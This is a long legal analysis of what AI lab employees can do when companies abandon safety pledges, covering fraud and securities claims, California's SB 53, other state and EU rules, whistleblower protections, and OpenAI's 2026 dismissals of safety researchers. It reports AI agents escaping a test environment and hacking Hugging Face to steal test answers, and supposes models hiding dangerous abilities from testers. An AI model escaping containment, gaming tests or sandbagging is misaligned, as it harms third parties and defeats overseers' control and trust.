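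The date of discovery could decide the Seattle researcher's case. If she learned of the shortage from *Fortune*'s report on 21 May 2024, she has until May 2027 to sue. If she had reason to suspect in November 2023 that the pledge was not genuine, the deadline passed last month. Her complaints to colleagues would help her prove that the computing power never came, but they would also help OpenAI prove that she knew early on.

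The time limit for section 970 claims is less certain. California allows only one year for claims to a statutory penalty, and a company could argue that doubled damages are a penalty. An employee who wants doubled damages would be wise to assume she has one year.

The same problem affects anyone at Anthropic who thinks the pause pledge was never sincere. She would probably count the three-year limitation period from February 2026, when the company dropped the pledge, which gives her until February 2029. Anthropic could reply that the much wider exception of October 2024 should already have made her suspicious, which would move the deadline to October 2027.

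An employee who is unsure whether to sue can ask the company to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline for filing while they talk. The company has little reason to agree unless it would rather negotiate than face an immediate lawsuit. She should also keep her own dated notes of what she heard before she joined, but not copy confidential documents, because taking those could expose her to a claim by the company.

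### Employees as shareholders

Most of these recruits also received shares or options, so some of them might sue as investors. Under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 10b-5, a person who buys or sells shares can sue over a false statement that matters to investors, if the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The investor must also have relied on the statement and lost money when the truth came out.

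In Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores (1975), the US Supreme Court limited private federal securities fraud claims to people who bought or sold shares. The Second Circuit later held, in Yoder v. Orthomolecular Nutrition Institute (1985), that someone who agrees to take a job in return for shares has bought them. A researcher who negotiated for equity in place of salary therefore has a reasonable argument, but one who kept her shares after an assurance at a staff meeting does not. California fraud law, under Small v. Fritz Companies (2003), also allows a claim by someone who kept shares because of a lie, but she has to say specifically how many she would have sold, and when.

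Proving a loss is a bigger obstacle. Securities law compensates people for paying too much, and the shares of the leading AI companies have mostly risen. A lapse may even raise their value. If OpenAI moved computing power from alignment research to ChatGPT, it harmed the researcher's work but quite possibly made her equity worth more. The employees most likely to have lost money are those who exercised options at a high price, and paid tax on the gain, shortly before bad news about safety brought the price down.

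Once a company goes public, section 11 of the Securities Act lets people who buy shares sold under a registration statement sue the company over a materially false statement in it without proving that anyone lied. Shares that an employee received years earlier do not qualify. Opinions get more protection, but in Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. A filing that calls a safety process adequate but omits that the company's own testers had said otherwise could fall under that rule. SB 53 also forbids large developers from making certain false statements about catastrophic risk, but an employee cannot sue for damages under it.

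Listing documents may weaken the claims of future recruits. Companies going public have good reason to warn investors that their safety policies might change, and a candidate who could have read such a warning will find it harder to argue that she reasonably relied on a promise that they wouldn't. Someone who joins Anthropic in 2027 and later sues will have to explain why she believed a recruiter over its listing documents, which Mowshowitz has already read as a sign that the company would not slow down alone.

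### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI, has sued the company over events that partly fit this pattern, although he makes a different claim. In a lawsuit filed in federal court in California in November 2025, he alleged that Figure had dismissed him in September, days after he made his most direct safety complaints. He said he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations falsehoods.

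According to Gruendel, Figure showed two prospective investors a safety plan he had written, and they then invested. He alleges that the company gutted the plan in the same month the funding round closed, and that he warned this could look fraudulent. If he is right about the timing, the investors have a stronger misrepresentation claim than he does, because they invested after seeing the plan. An employee who joined after seeing it could make much the same argument. Gruendel was already working at Figure when he wrote the plan, so it did not persuade him to take the job, and he is suing mainly over what happened to him when he objected.

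## Laws that require companies to follow their published policies

An employee who sues for breach of contract or fraud has to show that the company made her a promise or told her a lie. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was signed in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, it has required the largest AI developers to follow their own published safety policies, whether or not anyone relied on them. The companies owe this duty to the state, not to their employees, and each company's duty is only as strict as the policy it writes.

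SB 53 took effect after most of the well-known lapses, and it had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause.

### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text of the law. A large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework documents the developer's procedures for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human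 oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it protects its model weights and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. But the statute only requires the company to describe its approach to each subject. It sets no thresholds or precautions, so even a lax framework can comply.

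The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The change doesn't need anyone's approval, and the statute sets no standard for the justification. A new rule could therefore be in force for a month before the public, or most of the staff, heard about it.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Because a statement must meet both conditions, an executive who honestly but carelessly announces that the company has followed its framework may still have broken the law.

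This makes the state's case much easier than an employee's fraud claim, since the state doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive or that anyone relied on the statement. The ban also covers statements outside published documents. If a recruiter tells a candidate that outside experts test every frontier model before release, and they don't, that could be a violation, though the company would probably argue that the recruiter wasn't speaking for it.

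### Who can enforce it

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company required to have a framework. The statute doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that ignores its framework for three months has committed one violation or many.

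An employee therefore cannot sue for the penalty herself. She might try California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private people sue over business practices that break other statutes, sometimes even when those statutes give them no right to sue. SB 53 helps her a little by preserving rights and remedies under existing law. But she would have to show that she lost money or property because of the violation, and the court could order only an injunction or restitution, which is the return of what the company took from her. A researcher who received her full salary has little to get back. The company would also argue that the legislature deliberately left enforcement to the Attorney General. No court appears to have decided the question.

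The framework is useful to an employee as evidence. The company must now publish a reason for each material change, and she can compare that reason with what executives told her when they hired her. The reason is also a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so it could break the law if it is materially false. For example, the Attorney General may have a case if a company says it dropped a rule because of its competitors, but its internal documents show that the rule was too expensive. SB 53 protects some employees who report this.

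### Which companies and models it covers

The law requires only large frontier developers to have a framework. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion basic arithmetic steps). It counts as large if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. LawAI, a research institute, also counted Elon Musk's xAI as a frontier developer, but not a large one. The law may have covered other companies without outsiders knowing, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for training. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests that it expected the law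 to apply to it.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. The disclosure came in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that each lab should hold back at agreed levels of capability until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported the figure. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quoted Anthropic as adding that many of the models used "considerably less" and said the company had confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so Anthropic's figure is roughly comparable with the law's threshold.

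Anthropic may still be covered, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, even if it has only started training that model. A commenter replying to backslashN pointed out that "most" means Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. If either did, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, since its revenue is far above $500 million.

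The computing-power threshold matters more for the models below it. SB 53 requires the framework to apply to the company's "frontier models", and its definition of catastrophic risk also refers only to those models. If Anthropic broke its framework while developing a Claude model below the threshold, it could argue that it had not broken SB 53, even though Anthropic says that some of these models pushed the frontier. An employee working on such a model may find that the law doesn't cover the work she is worried about. She also may not know how much computing power went into the model.

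Companies keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing power, so a fixed threshold will probably miss a growing number of capable models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify them. The legislature would have to approve any new definition. Pachocki and Kaplan discussed a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It leaves out the later stage, in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science, and outsiders would find it at least as hard to check as computing power.

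### How a rewrite shrinks the duty

Suppose SB 53 covers both a company and the model it is training. In March, the company's tests show that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company's framework calls for stronger security at that point, but that security will not be ready until June. At least one competitor has a similar model and weak precautions. The company continues training the model.

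If the framework says the company will pause until its security is ready, the Attorney General has a simple case. The test results, the date of the security upgrade and the training records would prove the breach. If the company announced in April that it was following its framework, it also made a false statement. The two violations could cost it up to $2 million.

If the framework instead used the wording of Anthropic's RSP version 3.0, the company would promise to "strongly consider" pausing in a close race with a careless rival. To prove a breach, the Attorney General would have to show that the company did not seriously consider it. The minutes of one long meeting would probably be enough to defeat that claim. The company would still have to keep its more definite promises, such as publishing a risk report on time, but it could lawfully keep training.

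A company could also start with the first wording and change to the second in mid-April. It would be liable for the few weeks of training before the change, but not for anything afterwards, as long as it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. If it made the change in February, before the tests, it would not be liable at all.

The law therefore gives companies some reason to write vaguely, because they can be penalized for breaking a precise promise, and a promise to "consider" something is almost impossible to break. The penalty is too small to be a company's main reason for rewriting its policy. Anthropic's lawyers presumably noticed the difference, but nothing suggests that SB 53 caused the company's rewrite, for which it gave other reasons.

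Because Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework separate from the RSP, it could also argue that the state was never able to enforce the pledge to pause. The Attorney General could reasonably reply that the RSP fits the statutory definition of a framework, whatever Anthropic calls it, because it is a documented procedure for managing catastrophic risk. But that argument would not have kept the pledge in force, because Anthropic published the new version and its reasons on the day the change took effect, within the 30-day limit.

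SB 53's defenders would say this flexibility is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to settle on good rules now. The law therefore leaves companies to design their own precautions and is meant to produce evidence that governments can check and use for later laws. That is a sensible aim for a regulator, but it does very little for an employee who took a job because of a particular company rule.

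### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards that the framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

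OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It argued that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

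The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who had read the documents, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

SB 53's good-faith exception applies to statements, so it could excuse OpenAI for saying that it had complied if that was an honest and reasonable reading of its framework. The exception does not apply to the duty to comply, so if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI would have broken the law even if it had sincerely misread the document. If OpenAI's clarification changed what the framework required, instead of explaining it, OpenAI arguably also had to publish a modified framework and a justification.

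The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed in the ten months since. It is unclear whether the office accepted OpenAI's reading, is still investigating or had other priorities. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to choose a safety plan, change it when it needs to and be honest about it.

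### An incident that nobody had to report

A breach of a framework is hard to prove without information from inside the company. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their test. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents joined the attack and that a state emergency official told legislators in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

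Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The agents may have been deceptive, and the test was not designed to make them attack another company. But it is hard to show that an attack with limited costs and no injuries made a catastrophe materially more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that a state often needs a report before it can answer such questions.

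OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the attack. In August it asked California to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November, the state published recommendations that go much further. Under these, the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing during training and after release, and be able to order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom had also recently signed two laws on independent assessors and AI auditors.

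Minimum standards would help most with the problem of companies rewriting their policies. If the state required a certain level of security before a company could train a dangerous model, the company could not remove that rule by editing its policy. But these are recommendations, and the legislature has yet to act on most of them.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires companies to publish a framework, and its thresholds are similar. Its rules are stricter, though, because companies must report incidents within 72 hours and repeat offenders can face penalties of up to $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)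 compares with the other two. All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have counted as one under any of them.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show compliance. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, while Meta refused.

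Signatories must write a safety framework, follow it, give the European Commission's AI Office a copy, and record how and why they change it. They also agree to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is a kind of pause rule that a company cannot remove by changing its own policy. The company proposes the criteria for acceptable risk, which weakens the rule, but the AI Office can challenge the company's judgment, whereas SB 53 mainly lets California check whether a company did what it had written.

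The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European rules may therefore cover some Claude models that SB 53 does not.

| Rules | Who must follow them | Who enforces them | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in revenue | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
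| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act with Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | The companies that signed | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None |

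For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it is too early to say how it will use it. None of these rules entitles an employee to damages because the company broke its framework.

### The White House Accord and federal override

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

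For employees, the Accord is another public commitment that the company could abandon. The auditors may still help employees indirectly, because they would create a record of the company's practices that its executives did not write. But employees would need access to that record, and nothing in the published terms suggests they will get it.

Federal law could also override California's SB 53. The statute does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for legislation to override them, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself.

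In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would have overridden some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part after safety advocates objected. No federal law overriding SB 53 appears to be in force. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still normally need Trump's signature, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that disagreements over definitions and scope have blocked legislation before.

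The content of a federal law would matter as much as whether it overrode state laws. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that federal agencies should be able to set safety standards and enforce them. It also pointed out that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and so can update a law like SB 53 as AI changes. Congress would probably be much slower. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, companies would have to follow their own frameworks nationwide, but the states could no longer stop them from weakening those frameworks.

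If Congress overrode state AI safety laws, an employee might still be able to sue under contract or fraud law. Those laws apply to every employer, and Congress often leaves such general laws in place when it overrides state rules for a particular industry. She would need to check the wording of the federal law, because a broad ban on state rules about AI safety could let a company argue that her lawsuit was an attempt to regulate it.

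## Legal protection for employees who report a lapse

An employee can't sue a company for breaking its safety framework, but she can report the breach to people who can. Whether the law protects her job if she does depends on what she reports and to whom. American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and a company that drops a voluntary safety policy has usually broken no law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower law did not help the OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff who signed an open letter in 2024, because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet". California has since narrowed this gap.

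### What any employee in California can report

Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which Shouse Law reprints in full, applies to every industry. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute or regulation, even if she turns out to be wrong. She can report it to a government agency, the police, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law also protects her if the company suspects that she has reported a violation or is about to, and if she refuses to take part in breaking the law.

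Before 2026 this did little for someone whose company had quietly stopped following its safety policy. SB 53 changed that by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee can now report either, including someone in sales or recruitment. An employee can also refuse a manager's request to draft a post saying that the company has followed its framework if she knows it hasn't.

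Section 970, which bans luring people to move for work with knowingly false statements, may also help. If an employee told her manager that recruiters were still advertising computing power the company had decided not to provide, she would arguably be reporting a violation of that section, even though the pledge was voluntary.

Section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets, which matters a great deal at an AI company because the evidence of a lapse may be unpublished test results or training methods. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) partly fills this gap by giving immunity to someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employee is therefore much safer showing a document to her own lawyer than to a former colleague.

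### Dangers that break no law

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also added sections 1107 to 1107.1 to the Labor Code. These sections prohibit a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee who reports that the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rules.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI notes that a court could read this broadly or narrowly. Theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident, so a broad reading might include every security engineer, while a narrow one might include only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. The company must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by writing to each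 of them every year. An employee who gets the yearly letter has good evidence that the company considers her covered.

A covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

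The danger also has to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a cyberattack that a person directed a model to carry out. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, has no such threshold. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety and covers independent contractors.

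California's whistleblower rules don't cover contractors, although AI companies often hire them for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that she was really an employee.

The whistleblower sections cover more models than the rest of SB 53. The framework duty applies only to models above the computing-power threshold, but the whistleblower sections' definition of catastrophic risk refers to any "foundation model". If Anthropic is a frontier developer because of one very large model, a covered employee there could also report a danger from a smaller Claude model that the framework duty doesn't cover.

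### Where the reports go

Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director the employee has accused.

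Anonymity may not last long on a team of eight people, and nothing in the statute explicitly stops a company from trying to find out who wrote a report. LawAI also found that an employee can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if the company identified and dismissed her.

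A covered employee could have full protection for a report to the state that nobody has the power to act on. The Attorney General can sue when a company breaks its framework, but LawAI doubts that the office has a clear mandate to act when a danger breaks no law, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over such risks. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of these reports, which should give the first indication of how many people make them.

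### Proving retaliation

Companies rarely admit to dismissing someone for speaking up, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. In California, the employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) traces this rule for section 1102.5 to Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, said his supervisor told him to mistint slow-selling paint so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. The California Supreme Court held that employees don't have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext, which lower courts had often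 required. SB 53 uses the same test.

The test is generous, but it only helps an employee who has made a protected report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues emphasise how hard retaliation is to prove, but she might first have trouble showing that her report was protected. Harm to children from a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so she would have to show that she reasonably believed the launch was illegal.

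Section 1102.5 carries a penalty of up to $10,000, which goes to the employee. That is about ten days' salary for a researcher on $360,000 a year, and too little to matter to her employer. Her lawsuit can cost the company more, because she can also claim lost pay, legal fees and possibly the equity she would have earned. She is claiming what she lost by being out of a job, so she doesn't have to prove that taking the job made her poorer, a requirement that defeats many of the contract claims.

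SB 53 also lets a covered employee who has been fired ask for a temporary injunction, and the judge must consider whether the firing would scare her colleagues into silence. If there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, the court must grant appropriate relief, which stays in force during an appeal. A judge could conceivably order the company to reinstate her while the case continues.

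She can also complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, normally within a year. But in June 2026 the California Department of Industrial Relations' list of laws the commissioner enforces, *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, included section 1102.5 and not section 1107.1. So someone who reported a danger that broke no law will probably have to go to court, or to arbitration if her contract requires it.

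### Going to the press

Neither section protects an employee who takes her concerns to a journalist, and LawAI notes that there is no explicit exception even for imminent danger. The company can dismiss her and sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement.

Section 232.5 of the Labor Code may give a researcher a little protection. It forbids employers to punish employees for disclosing information about working conditions, and it does not limit whom they can tell. It might protect a researcher who told a reporter that her team could not get the computers it needed, but almost certainly not one who described a model's ability to design pathogens. It is also unlikely to protect anyone who reveals trade secrets.

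Suppose a covered employee reports a danger to the Attorney General on Monday, gives an interview on Wednesday and loses her job on Friday. The company can argue that it dismissed her because of the interview. If she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove that the interview alone would have led it to dismiss her. But if the company never learned of her confidential report, the report cannot have contributed. Confidentiality therefore makes retaliation less likely but a later claim harder to prove.

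### Three kinds of lapse

Employees have the least protection when a company rewrites its policy openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped the pledge to pause. As long as the company publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, the change itself doesn't violate SB 53, so section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who complains about it. She can still check whether the published reasons are materially false, which may be a violation. If she is a covered employee, she can also report a specific danger that the change has created.

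A company that secretly stops following its SB 53 framework breaks the law, and any employee can report it. A promise in another document, such as Anthropic's RSP, is a harder case. The company might say that the RSP isn't its SB 53 framework, but the employee needs only a reasonable belief that it is. She can also point to any public statement that the company is still following the policy. A pledge of computing power is less clearly covered by SB 53, unless the company still presents it as one of the ways it manages catastrophic risk.

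In the last kind of case, the company breaks no rule. Suppose tests show that a model can hide dangerous abilities from its testers, and the company's framework doesn't address the problem. The law protects a covered employee who reports this to the Attorney General if she reasonably believes it creates a catastrophic risk. It doesn't protect a colleague in marketing who reads the same results, or the contractor who ran the tests, even though the contractor may understand them better than anyone.

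| What she reports to California's Attorney General | Covered employee | Other employee | Contractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company openly rewrote its policy | Only if the change creates a catastrophic danger or the stated reasons are false | Only if the stated reasons are false | No protection |
| The company is secretly breaking its framework | Protected | Protected | No protection |
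| A catastrophic danger that breaks no rule | Protected | No protection | No protection |

### Federal law

Federal law gives much stronger protection to people who report fraud against investors than to people who report dangerous AI. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy technology company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards.

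In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had made a similar complaint to the SEC about OpenAI, alleging that its agreements made staff waive whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action since. Even a successful complaint would have protected only communications with the SEC about securities law. That would not help an employee worried about biological weapons unless the company had misled investors about that risk.

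Once a company's shares are registered, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) protects employees from retaliation for reporting suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. The Act has long applied to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and applies to Anthropic with its stock market listing. Anthropic said in its listing documents that it had met its threshold for AI-driven research. An employee with good reason to think such a statement was false could report it as possible fraud on investors, whether or not SB 53 covered her. The Act also covers people who work for a public company's contractors. A worker has only 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor, and employers cannot force these claims into arbitration.

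The Dodd-Frank Act (2010) protects employees of private companies too, and offers double back pay. But the US Supreme Court held in Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018) that the Act protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Most people tell their manager first, and they may lose their jobs before they qualify for protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would close the gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It has no 50-death threshold, and employers could not require arbitration.

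In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to expand the current proposals. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The whistleblower bill does not appear to have become law. If it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

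### The United Kingdom and the European Union

A researcher at Google DeepMind in London has stronger legal protection. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report information if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not break a rule or threaten more than one person. The breach can be of foreign law, so she could report that Google had violated its SB 53 framework. The protection applies from her first day of work, has no cap on compensation, and covers agency workers and some contractors.

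British law can also protect someone who goes to the press. She must reasonably believe the information is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. She must usually have raised the matter with her employer or an official body first, unless she had reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal would probably be more sympathetic to a researcher who described a danger in general terms than to one who published the test results.

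In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It also covers contractors, job applicants and relatives who work in the same field. Once a worker has shown that she made a report and was then treated badly, the employer must prove that the two were unrelated. She can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

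The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a European employee can report that her company's precautions are inadequate even if they match its published policy. In California, only a covered employee could make that report, and only above the threshold. But the directive works through national laws and is unlikely to help someone who works in San Francisco.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

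On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside testing group, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and worked with other AI companies on keeping models monitorable, which includes being able to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

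OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR.

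The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that the company was still developing during the investigation. Balesni, they said, had kept his managers informed, discussed his work with executives and board members, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They said Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked for her access to end, but the IT department failed to remove it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they wrote, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information for an article about less monitorable models.

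Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the researchers could lose a whistleblower claim even if theirs is accurate. They were very probably covered employees, since assessing this kind of risk was their job. But section 1107.1 doesn't protect disclosures to METR, because it is a private nonprofit, or to researchers at rival companies. If no law protects a conversation, an employer in an at-will state can dismiss someone for it, even if it was well-meant, useful and part of her job.

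Balesni's conversations with executives and board members are a better basis for a claim, because those people had authority over him. He would have to show that he told them about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger, and that doing so contributed to his dismissal. A warning that models were becoming harder to monitor might qualify if he linked it to a model escaping its developer's control. The three do not claim in the letter to have reported a violation of law. Wang's message about the email account went to a manager, but it did not concern a danger or a breach.

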